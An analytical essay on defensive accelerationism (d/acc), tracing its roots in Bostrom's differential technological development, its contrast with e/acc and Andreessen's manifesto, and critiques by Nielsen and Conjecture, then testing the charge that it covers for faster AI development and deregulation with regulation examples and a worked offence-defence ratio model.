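# Does defensive accelerationism serve as cover for faster AI development and deregulation?

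## What defensive accelerationism is and where it came from

Defensive accelerationism, usually shortened to d/acc, is the view that society should speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help people do harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named it in a November 2023 essay. His examples include vaccines, air filters, secure software and fact-checking tools. He intends the idea to apply to all technology, but most of the debate about it concerns artificial intelligence.

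Some critics in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm, say that a preference for defence seldom stops anyone from building anything. They argue that the label mainly makes faster AI development, and opposition to regulating it, look responsible. Defenders reply that d/acc differs from the belief that all faster progress is good. The history partly supports both sides. Buterin adopted a principle that a philosopher had published two decades earlier, and he used it to answer people who wanted no restraints on AI.

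### Bostrom's principle

The principle comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a philosopher's survey of the ways humanity might wipe itself out or permanently ruin its future. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody will probably develop it. Because the world has many independent states and limited surveillance, some people will evade a ban, at least where the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. Bostrom thought an imperfect ban was sometimes good enough, as with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could end humanity if the banned technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild.

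Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. The resulting policy, which he called differential technological development, was to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The order matters because a secret is very hard to take back once many people know it, so the defence should be in place before the weapon spreads.

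Bostrom was serious about slowing dangerous technologies. Elsewhere in the paper, he imagined that a laboratory had just built a machine that could assemble almost any structure atom by atom, and that destructive devices would be easier to make with it than defences. In that case, he wanted temporary but effective limits on its use and thorough monitoring, and he would accept force as a last resort against a state that refused to join.

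Even so, the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), found him too dismissive of ordinary bans. Nielsen observed that people have good reason to fit locks on a house even though locks will not stop a determined burglar. He also noted that people tend to shorten the principle to working on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones. The shortened version loses something, because it guides only a person's own work and leaves everybody else free to continue the dangerous work.

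Differential development has included a safety argument for faster AI from the start. Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He granted that it has dangers of its own, but thought that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and help build defences against other threats sooner. Nielsen objected that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and suspected that few people would now count work on it as differential development. He still found it at least plausible that such work may turn out to be essential.

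### The accelerationists

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Several people replied asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* set out the movement's ideas, basing a political conclusion on physics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more energy, and that this tendency produced life, intelligence and capitalism, in which competing firms seek out useful energy for the whole civilization. It claims that planners cannot do this because their models are too simple for a chaotic system, and that regulation suppresses the variety on which adaptation depends. *Notes* therefore concludes that it is best to let the free market find uses for a new technology.

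The movement aims to hasten the "technocapital singularity", the notes' term for the limit towards which the process supposedly runs. Its founders say they have no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. One reader replied below the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her decay. The objection is fair, because a tendency in nature is not by itself a reason to help it along.

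Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, stated a similar outlook more plainly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. He argued that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, since populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, under which people hold back from a new technology until they have good grounds to think it safe. His closing list of patron saints begins with Beff Jezos and a fellow e/acc writer, Bayeslord.

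This position is aptly called unconditional techno-optimism, because Andreessen offered no test for separating technologies that society should want sooner from those it should want later or never, and left that decision to the market.

### Buterin's reply

Six weeks later Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. The two men agree on much. Buterin showed a century of rising life expectancy in which both world wars appear only as dips. He called the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high", and he sided with e/acc against drug regulators who take too long over approvals. He wrote that arguments for slowing technology down made him "very uneasy", and that slowing even a single sector was risky because the sectors are so interconnected.

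Buterin disagreed with Andreessen that speed is enough. He argued that direction matters too, and that "the formula of 'maximize profit'" will not find the right direction by itself. City air became cleaner, the ozone layer began to heal and solar panels became cheap, he said, because people decided that these things should happen and organized governments, engineers and money around them. The ozone layer is a curious example for him to choose, because the Montreal Protocol, the treaty he credited, worked by making countries give up the chemicals that did the damage. That fits the half of Bostrom's principle that calls for slowing harmful technologies. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen added asbestos and the pesticide DDT to the list of things people have given up or restricted, and thought humans "actually quite good" at such decisions even when the industries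 are very profitable.

Buterin thought AI needed special care because it is a new kind of mind and could overtake the human one. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the average chance that AI would kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent. He also feared that if people survived, they might end up as pets of their machines, or a handful of rulers might use AI to watch a whole country so closely that no opposition could form. That last fear shapes the doctrine, because Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people great and secret power, and he wanted to reduce danger without such plans.

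The "d" stands first for defence, and also for decentralization, democracy and differential. These ideas are linked by the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect. Where protection is easy, people have less need of a strong authority to keep them safe. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, a loosely governed country whose mountains helped it survive among dangerous neighbours. He suggested that technology can play the same role, since better computer security gives governments less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

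Buterin sorted defensive technology into four kinds. Physical defence is more about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail than about missile shields, since broken supply chains would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defence covers clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that laboratories anywhere can make, with the goal of making a vaccine widely available within a month of a new pandemic. The other two kinds protect information, and he divided them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with attacks where they readily agree, such as theft from a digital wallet, and includes secure chips, hardened operating systems, and cryptography that lets someone prove a fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else. Information defence deals with rumours and propaganda, where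 agreement is much harder. His example was Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

This is a practical programme, and parts of it were already under way. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, was paying for open-source work on air quality, vaccines and testing. But Buterin admitted that the list did not yet address "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. For that he proposed building AI tools that extend human thinking, then interfaces between brains and computers, and eventually perhaps merging the two. He reasoned that unless a world government could police every small group with a few processors, somebody would eventually create a superintelligence, and unaided humans would be no match for it.

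### The half he left vague

Buterin said much less about how to slow anything down. He wrote that technologies that favour attack "should be discouraged", but didn't say who should do it or how. He came closest to proposing a rule for AI when he asked whether agreements to ban the most advanced research outright might be more popular than schemes to license it. He had asked his followers on social media to choose between a ten-year delay for everybody and a ten-year head start for one company, government or international body, and a majority preferred the delay in all nine polls. Nielsen pointed out that this evidence is weak because people who follow a founder of Ethereum are likely to dislike central control already. Buterin disliked it too, and thought that licensing might lower the risk of extinction but could raise the risk of a permanent tyranny.

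Buterin's experience advising Gitcoin, a scheme within Ethereum that lets a community direct money to projects it values, helps explain the gap. He had proposed that contributors should also be able to pay a dollar to take money away from a project they thought harmful, and "lots of people hated it." He concluded that groups without a central authority find it far harder to act against a bad thing than to support a good one. Anyone who wants both decentralization and limits on dangerous technology faces this difficulty, and in 2023 Buterin mostly dealt with it by writing about beneficial technologies. He told libertarian readers that d/acc accepts government intervention where cultural pressure fails, but he didn't name a specific intervention.

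He also wanted to win over developers. As he heard it, the AI safety movement mainly told them to stop, whereas e/acc told them they were already heroes. His alternative "gives developers something to do": they could build, and build profitably, if they chose their projects with more care. He presented d/acc to supporters of e/acc as a more selective version of e/acc. To effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and worry a great deal about AI, he presented it as a rebranding of differential technological development. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because Bostrom's principle of differential technological development includes a duty to hold back dangerous technologies, and e/acc arose to reject such duties.

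Nielsen admired the essay, but within two days he pointed out that Buterin had not specified how markets should change to make safety more profitable. Safety is a public good, he wrote, because everyone benefits from it and too few people pay for it. He added that Buterin had not addressed how to avoid developing technologies that nobody could govern once the knowledge was out. In a follow-up thirteen months later, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin admitted that his first essay had no specific strategy to "slow down the bad" beyond "vague appeals" against risky forms of superintelligence. He then proposed liability rules and a way to restrict the world's computing power in an emergency.

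The investor Matt Clifford uses a related label, def/acc, for building companies that make defensive technology, without Buterin's emphasis on decentralization. Entrepreneurs First, the start-up investor that Clifford co-founded, runs a def/acc programme. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, mentioned the programme when introducing its interview with Buterin.

### Three kinds of AI rule

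Whether d/acc helps or hinders regulation depends on which regulation one has in mind, and three kinds come up again and again.

Safety duties oblige a developer to take precautions before anything has gone wrong. The best-known example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to safety-test a model before release if they had spent more than $100 million training it, or more than $10 million fine-tuning it (adapting an existing model by further training). A looser version is a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted to impose one on AI firms and to let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

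Liability lets someone who suffers harm sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful without any official telling it what to do. The hard part is deciding whether to sue the person who used the AI system, the business that offered it as a service (the deployer), or the developer who built it. Users decide what the system does, but an individual could never pay for a catastrophe. Developers often can, though they may have had little idea what a stranger would do with their model. A law can combine liability with safety duties, and SB 1047 would have made developers liable if they took too little care.

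Preemption is a federal law or order that stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. It determines who may regulate AI companies and doesn't necessarily require anything of the companies themselves. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte offered a draft in the House of Representatives that would override state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws.

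The effect of preemption on the companies therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. If it replaces them with a strong duty of care and a power to block models, the companies will face one national rule that may well be stricter. If it replaces them with nothing, preemption is deregulation. A person who calls for "one national standard" could be asking for either.

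## The critique, claim by claim

The charge that d/acc serves as cover for faster AI development and deregulation rests on three claims:

- The constraint claim is that the word "differential" rarely stops anyone from building what they already wanted to build.
- The respectability claim is that the label makes accelerating AI more acceptable to the public, employees and lawmakers.
- The regulation claim is that people who use the label tend to oppose rules on AI.

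Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a slogan that doesn't constrain anyone is harmless if it doesn't persuade anyone either. People who use the label may oppose regulation because they always have. Many of Buterin's followers probably disliked central control long before the term d/acc existed.

The constraint claim matters most. If a preference for defence makes people give up dangerous projects, they deserve the respectability that comes with it, and the label isn't a cover.

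### Deliberate cover or side effect

The strong version of the charge is that people adopt the label to win approval or hold off regulation, knowing it won't change what they build. Proving this requires evidence of knowledge and intent, such as an internal message or a company renaming an existing AI project "defensive" without changing its plans. Opposition to a particular bill isn't enough, since sincere people and cynics can oppose the same bill.

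The weak version of the critique is that the label speeds up AI development or weakens the rules, whatever its users intend. This is legitimation, which means making an activity more acceptable without changing it. The critic no longer has to prove a motive, but does have to compare what people do under the label with what they would have done without it. If a programmer would have joined e/acc and built an AI system that breaks into computers, but because of d/acc builds one that repairs them, the label has made the world safer. If she would have campaigned for a pause in AI development, but because of d/acc founds an AI company, the label has sped up AI development. There are surely people of both kinds, but nobody seems to have counted them.

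What is known about d/acc's audience doesn't settle whether it serves as cover. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin, the host remarked that both Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had retweeted his 2023 essay. Andreessen had put "existential risk" on his list of enemies six weeks before the essay came out. A critic could take his retweet as a sign that d/acc requires nothing of people like him. But retweeting takes almost no effort, and he may just have liked the passages on how much good technology has done.

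a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, later hosted a debate titled *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic. The show notes describe e/acc as pushing progress forward as fast as possible and d/acc as "accelerating more carefully". The other two speakers were a16z crypto's chief technology officer and the founder of Eliza Labs. One segment covered whether to slow AI down, but the notes present a choice between two kinds of acceleration, roughly as the respectability claim predicts. However, the debate also brought Buterin's worries about concentrated power and loss of control to an audience that may not hear them often.

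### Speeding up the good without slowing the bad

In *d/acc*, Buterin wrote that the most compelling argument against his first essay came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that people could build all the beneficial technologies on his list if they had half a century to prepare, but that AI matching humans across the board may be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. They concluded that people must also slow harmful technologies, which means passing "powerful regulations that may make powerful people upset". Buterin accepted the point and replied with his proposals for liability and a soft pause, meaning an emergency cut in the world's computing power.

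This objection is that d/acc is too slow, and someone can raise it while believing that every supporter is sincere. Fitting the world's buildings with air filters or rewriting its insecure software would take many years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Even if every defensive project succeeded, most could be finished only after the danger had arrived.

The objection does support the constraint claim, at least for the 2023 version of the doctrine. That version relied on builders to choose their projects well and made no provision for those who didn't. Nobody controls who uses the d/acc name, either. Buterin complained that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and that many others keen on decentralized AI pay too little attention to defence.

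Another problem is that the successes that encouraged Buterin, such as cleaner city air and the healing ozone layer, came years after the damage had begun. People saw the harm, argued about it and fixed it. That works only if people survive the first failure, and they might not survive one involving the ungovernable technologies that worried Nielsen. He found d/acc "very sensible" if no such technologies exist, but only a good start if they do.

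AI might also help attackers more than defenders in some areas, however carefully people choose their projects. Manipulation is a plausible case, because a company can train a system to get people to click, pay or vote by measuring whether they did. A system that protects people from manipulation has to distinguish it from honest persuasion, and there is no agreed way to measure the difference.

People would also need a reason to keep choosing defence year after year. Nielsen called Buterin's appeal to developers "largely a values-based argument" and doubted that values would be enough to supply a public good. He pointed out that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

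In his later notes on differential development, Nielsen described when markets reward safety. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the first year. The Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Customers bore the danger themselves and could see it at once. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on outsiders, builds up slowly or is hard to measure. An engineered pandemic, for example, would mostly kill people who had never bought anything from the company whose product made it possible.

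A developer who follows d/acc in such a market loses revenue to competitors who don't. Approval from like-minded people can keep developers committed for a while despite that loss. But founders retire and funds change hands, so somebody has to teach the norm to each new group, whereas a tax or a liability rule affects even people who have never heard of d/acc. This reliance on voluntary norms is probably the most practical weakness of the 2023 programme, and Buterin's later support for liability was a step towards fixing it. Culture still matters, since legislators seldom pass costly rules that nobody already believes in.

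### The dispute over accelerating problems

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argued against people who worry about AI but still find reasons to speed it up. It held that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI above 10 percent should treat faster public progress as plainly bad, and should make an exception only when the case is overwhelming. The piece came out nine months before Buterin named d/acc, so it can't be a criticism of d/acc.

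*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that investors' money, academic prestige and public excitement all reward people who make AI more capable, so people will find arguments for doing so faster than arguments against. A single group can also act on such an argument without anyone else's consent. If ten groups weigh the same risky step, it still happens even if only the most optimistic one takes it. Conjecture compared the situation to justifying theft when you get the money.

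Selective funding is the best available mechanism for the weak version of the charge, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose a hundred people think honestly about whether building AI for defence makes the world safer, and half conclude that it does. Investors can fund that half. Ten years later, those people have companies, staff and much larger audiences than the other half. Their argument has spread because it was profitable, whether or not it was true. That is a good reason to examine the argument more closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

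An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind and at CHAI, a research centre for safe AI, objected in the comments that these incentives didn't match life in either place. The researcher said that safety researchers there were uncomfortable with the thought of contributing to a disaster, that their friends expected them to work on safety, and that hardly anyone had put effort into persuading them to advance capabilities. One of the post's authors replied that safety researchers also belong to the wider world, and that many work at companies developing advanced AI. The author's description probably fits d/acc better, since Buterin appealed to developers and told them they could build profitable things.

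They also disagreed about how much harm a little acceleration does. Conjecture argued that progress compounds, so a small push early on could bring catastrophe much closer, and illustrated this with a curve. It was answering the argument that a safety researcher may as well publish a useful technique if others will find it soon anyway. Its example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

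The researcher pointed out that the curve didn't support this. If capability *C* grows exponentially, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, then a push that multiplies it by a factor *m* brings every later threshold forward by ln(*m*)/*k*, no matter when the push happens. If capability doubles each year, a 10 percent jump brings them forward by about 50 days. The push on Conjecture's graph looked small, but the shift it caused equalled a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

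The author said the graph was only meant to build intuition, and gave another example in which a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. The researcher asked why the author was now counting dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount early and late.

Another commenter, more sympathetic to Conjecture, suggested that an early push might matter more if growth were faster than exponential. This holds if, for example, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*². Capability then becomes infinite at a finite date, and a 10 percent jump in capability removes one eleventh of the time remaining, which is about eleven months when ten years are left but only about a month when one year is left. The effect of early acceleration therefore depends on the growth law, which nobody in the exchange claimed to know.

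The researcher's method is still useful for judging a d/acc project that advances AI as a by-product. The downside is roughly the time everyone else would have needed to make the same progress. That is almost zero for a tool that finds software flaws using a year-old model. It is six months for a new training method that puts the whole field six months ahead, even if its inventor uses it only to write secure code.

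Conjecture also argued against quickly drawing out whatever existing systems can do to avoid a sudden shock later. Researchers call a system's undiscovered abilities an overhang. Conjecture's counterexample was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason in steps. A small group of enthusiasts knew about the technique for a few years before it spread. Laboratories then trained models to use it, and the models improved. Conjecture concluded from this that the delay had slowed progress considerably, though the researcher asked how it knew.

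The sympathetic commenter thought closing an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and doing so has no lasting effect on later progress. Those conditions are hard to meet because an impressive demonstration tends to attract more money.

A bolder case for acceleration is that releasing a weak system to the public can alarm society into adapting while the stakes are low. Image generators arguably taught people to distrust photographs before anyone could do much worse with the technology. Restraint can also backfire, as it did when alcohol prohibition enriched organized crime in the United States. But the strategy works only if developers know roughly where the real danger begins and can stop before they reach it. Competing companies are badly placed to do either, and without some means of stopping them, this case is open to the objection that Buterin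 found most compelling.

### Who makes the full charge

It is hard to find a critic who names d/acc and makes all three claims against it. Critics have made parts of the argument, often while discussing something else, and the full critique combines those parts.

The accusation of cover is clearest in *Effective obfuscation*, from technology critic Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed. White called effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses, and thought both gave people an easy way to present themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders. This is the respectability claim, but White made it about two other movements. It doesn't automatically apply to d/acc, because e/acc means going as fast as possible, while d/acc, at least on paper, means leaving some things alone.

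Nielsen's criticism applied more directly to d/acc when he listed it with e/acc, effective altruism and progress studies as versions of "technocratic capitalism", meaning that they all leave power with the people who make technology, while everybody else has technology done to them. He also wrote that he didn't understand how d/acc related to particular companies, and wondered whether institutions such as OpenAI, Anthropic and venture capital were aligned with it. These are good questions for a critic to press, but Nielsen asked them as an admirer. He called the essay "a terrific vision" and never suggested that it was a disguise.

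The regulation claim has at least one counterexample. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges AI developers to devote a large share of their systems' thinking power to d/acc, which it defines as including governance mechanisms as well as defensive technology. One essay doesn't show what most people who use the label want. The essay also assumes that the developers will keep building very powerful AI, so someone who accepts the constraint claim could cite it as support.

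### Four signs of a binding constraint

A binding constraint is a rule that makes someone give up a project, a profit or a policy position they would otherwise have kept. There are four signs that d/acc, or any doctrine like it, places such a constraint on the people who profess it.

One is a stated exclusion, in which a person or fund names in advance the technologies it won't build or pay for. The wording has to be specific enough for an outsider to catch a breach, as "biological weapons" is. "Irresponsible AI" is too vague because hardly anyone thinks their own AI is irresponsible.

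A refused project is stronger evidence, because an exclusion is untested until someone gets a tempting offer. The project has to be one the person would otherwise have wanted. A fund that specializes in air filters proves little by turning down a missile company. But refusals usually happen in private, so a lack of public examples is only weak evidence that there were none.

It also matters whether someone other than the builder judges what counts as defensive. The builder knows the technology best but has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Nielsen wanted independent evaluations from diverse sources, repeated regularly because a technology's effects can change, and wondered whether prediction markets could help. An adviser the builder can overrule or dismiss would be a much weaker check.

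The last sign is support for a rule that would leave the supporter worse off overall. A chip maker shows it by calling for a limit on chips, which would reduce its sales, but not by calling for controls on synthetic DNA, which wouldn't affect its business. Support for expensive safety tests may not count when it comes from a large AI company, which might welcome them because its smaller rivals can't afford them. Opposing one bill doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who thinks it is badly written can still show this sign by backing a better one that would hurt them just as much.

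## What the word "differential" would have to rule out

Nobody can tell whether a fund has broken its own rule unless the rule has a definite meaning, and "speed up defence more than offence" has at least three possible meanings. A supporter of d/acc might approve a project because it makes the balance between offence and defence worsen more slowly, because it lets protection keep up with danger, or because it does nothing to help attackers. The same project can pass one of these standards and fail another, and the constraint claim is much stronger against some of them than others.

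Let *O* stand for people's ability to attack each other and *D* for their ability to protect themselves. Both grow as technology improves, and the ratio *O*/*D* is a rough measure of danger. "Differential" could then mean any of these rules:

- On the ratio reading, a project is acceptable if it slows the growth of *O*/*D*.
- On the pace reading, a project is acceptable if defence, with the project's help, grows at least as fast as offence.
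- On the zero-offence reading, a project is acceptable only if it adds nothing to offence.

Writers on the subject lean towards different readings, usually without saying so. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's 2002 remark that developments which advance offence and defence equally are "neutral from a security perspective", and an advantage when responsible countries make them. That view is incompatible with the zero-offence reading. Anders Sandberg comes closer to the pace reading in *Differential Technology Development*, since he wants harmful technologies to develop more slowly than those that reduce their risks. Nielsen (2024) also comes closer to it in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, where he coins "coceleration" for advancing safety and capabilities together, on condition that safety stays "sufficiently well supplied".

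### A worked example

If offence grows by 30 percent a year and defence by 20 percent, the ratio of offence to defence rises by 8.3 percent in a year (1.30/1.20). Suppose a purely defensive project, such as a better air filter, adds 5 percentage points to the growth of defence, while a project that accelerates technology in general, such as a tool that makes every engineer more productive, adds 10 points to the growth of both.

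| | No project | Defence only | General acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of offence | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Yearly growth of defence | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Yearly growth of *O*/*D* | 8.3% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| Time for offence to double | 2.64 years | 2.64 years | 2.06 years |
| Defence at that point (start = 1) | 1.62 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Ratio reading | | acceptable | acceptable |
| Pace reading | | unacceptable | unacceptable |
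| Zero-offence reading | | acceptable | unacceptable |

The ratio reading does not rule out general acceleration. Someone could speed up everything, weapons included, and truthfully report that the balance was worsening more slowly than before. Even a project that did slightly more for attackers could qualify. If it added 10.5 points to offence and 10 to defence, the ratio would grow by 8.1 percent a year, still below 8.3 percent. If d/acc means no more than this, the constraint claim is largely right.

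The pace reading has the opposite fault, since it rules out the air filter, which harms nobody, because other people are building offence too quickly. It is therefore a poor rule for judging a single project, though a good one for judging a whole society's progress. In this example defence needs 10 extra points to keep up, twice what the filter supplies. Alternatively, people could apply both halves of Bostrom's principle by adding 5 points to defence and taking 5 off offence, so that both grow by 25 percent.

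The zero-offence reading rules out general acceleration, but taken literally, it would also rule out steel, electricity and roads, because they all help armies.

General acceleration only narrowly passes the ratio reading, and the result depends on how the acceleration works. Adding 10 percentage points to both growth rates raises the rate for defence by a half and the rate for offence by only a third, so the example favours defence. If growth compounds continuously instead of once a year, the ratio grows at the difference between the two rates, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. If general acceleration makes everything happen a third faster, the ratio grows by 11.3 percent a year, and the project fails on every reading. A tool that makes all engineers more productive seems closer to this last case. Anyone who defends general acceleration on d/acc grounds therefore has to explain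 why it would help the slower side more.

### What acceleration costs in time

The ratio also leaves out how much time society has to prepare. When offence grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles in ln 2/ln 1.30 years, or 2.64. General acceleration cuts that to 2.06 years, so society has seven months less to prepare, but its defences are stronger when offence doubles, at 1.72 times their starting level instead of 1.62.

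People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether acceleration is a good trade, because that depends on what holds protection back. Some think the bottleneck is technology, so what matters is how good the vaccines and secure software are when the new danger arrives. For them, 1.72 is better than 1.62 and the date hardly matters. Others think the bottleneck is institutions, such as legislatures, inspectorates and building codes, which don't speed up when engineers do. Suppose a law takes two and a half years to pass and enforce. Without general acceleration, it takes effect about seven weeks before offence doubles; with general acceleration, it takes effect more than five months after.

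In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) sides mostly with those who worry about institutions. He argues that society often meets new threats with coordinated responses "that move at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". His main example is fire. Nobody tries to make matches safe, but by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, alarms and meeting the fire code. Much of that is technology, but a sprinkler protects a building only after somebody has decided to install it. He also repeats a half-joking observation that the most basic high-containment biology laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property per square foot. If that is roughly right, people could already protect many buildings against germs but lack a strong enough reason to pay for it.

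But Nielsen does not think slowness is fatal. In his 2024 essay he points out that people have often solved problems just in time, in ways few had foreseen, and he expects AI to supply more and more of the world's safety. Those who see technology as the bottleneck can therefore reasonably reply that better tools might speed up institutions too.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, applies the argument about time to AI. He argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next systems they build will not destroy humanity. He thinks it is very important for AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to get AI to act as people intend, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But he says it still matters how much time those systems have, even if they do nearly all the work. If the same systems also speed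 up research on more powerful AI, automation is general acceleration, and whether it helps depends on which kind of research speeds up more.

The time left before transformative AI also matters. In an older post about safety work that speeds up AI as a by-product, Hobbhahn and Räuker argue that if transformative AI is close, "every tiny bit of acceleration is important time lost". If it is far off, they think some acceleration is easier to justify, for instance to keep the most capable systems in the hands of people who care about safety. They could not say which of the main views was best. From a search of papers published in 2021, they also estimated that about one AI paper in a hundred was about safety. The estimate is crude and old, but it shows why a push that helped every AI researcher equally would have mostly helped people who weren't working on safety.

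### Spillover

A project can also strengthen attackers by accident. Suppose offence and defence both start at 100, and a project adds 10 to defence and *s* to offence. The ratio of offence to defence becomes (100 + *s*)/110, which improves the defender's position only if *s* is less than 10. The ratio falls from 1 to about 0.95 if *s* is 4, and rises to about 1.05 if *s* is 15.

In general, a project that adds *x* to defence and *s* to offence lowers the ratio only if *s*/*O* is less than *x*/*D*. If offence stands at 150 and defence at 100, a project that adds 10 to defence can add almost 15 to offence and still lower the ratio. The further ahead attackers are, the more a project can help them and still count as an improvement. Anyone who judges projects by the ratio should therefore also track the level of offence.

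Spillovers do happen in defensive work. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people. In 2008 the FBI said it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen notes that the defence programme had given Ivins both the training and the anthrax. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's complaint about researchers who were looking for animal viruses that could start a pandemic and planned to publish the genomes in a list ranked by threat, which an attacker could use as easily as a vaccine maker.

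Secrecy helps only up to a point. Hobbhahn and Räuker warn that an organization can speed up its rivals even if it keeps its methods secret, because a striking result shows them what is possible.

The help to attackers may also arrive first. Anyone can download a genome the day it is published, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. If a project adds 4 to offence immediately and 10 to defence three years later, it makes the world more dangerous for three years. A funder who looks only at the final ratio of 0.95 will miss that.

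All these figures are invented, and the model has serious limits. Offence has no standard unit of measurement. A single number for defence combines protections that can't replace each other, such as flu vaccines and computer security. Real growth rates change, partly because attackers study each new defence and look for a way round it. The ratio also doesn't show who holds the technology, though the same weapon may be more or less dangerous in the hands of one government than in everybody's. The most serious limit is that the model treats danger as rising smoothly. If a technology lets a small group end civilization with one attack, a slightly better ratio isn't enough, and the zero-offence reading is the sensible one for that technology.

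### The risk sign problem

Perhaps a funder can do without units and just ask whether a technology raises or lowers risk. A convenient name for the difficulty of answering is the risk sign problem, where "sign" means plus or minus. Nielsen's notes on differential development give good examples.

Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back threaten terrible destruction, but their purpose is to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war. Nielsen thinks whether they count as defensive may depend on details such as a country's military doctrine and how easily it could use the same forces to strike first. Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles looked purely protective, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to attack, and that the Soviet Union might respond rashly.

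Two of Nielsen's other examples appear in Buterin's programme. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent machines, or they might let companies and governments influence what people think. Vaccines seem much more likely to reduce risk, but a country planning germ warfare would want to vaccinate its own side and deny the vaccine to the other. Nielsen still thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk on balance.

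His remaining example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of it that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. Others see it as a defence against global warming, though Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it.

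Nielsen found that people often deny there is any ambiguity, but some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive and others that they are "obviously" offensive. In his earlier reply to Buterin, Nielsen suggested asking whose interest a technology serves. He thought that question was often clearer but still tricky, because people who spread misinformation may sincerely believe they are helping.

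Whether a technology counts as defensive can also change with time. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer judged by the danger they knew about. Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The judgment can also change with what people fear. In 2002, when many people worried about tiny self-copying machines, Bostrom presented superintelligence as protection against them. By 2024 superintelligence had become the greater public worry, and Nielsen wondered how much people's sense of what counts as defensive depends on whatever danger comes most easily to mind.

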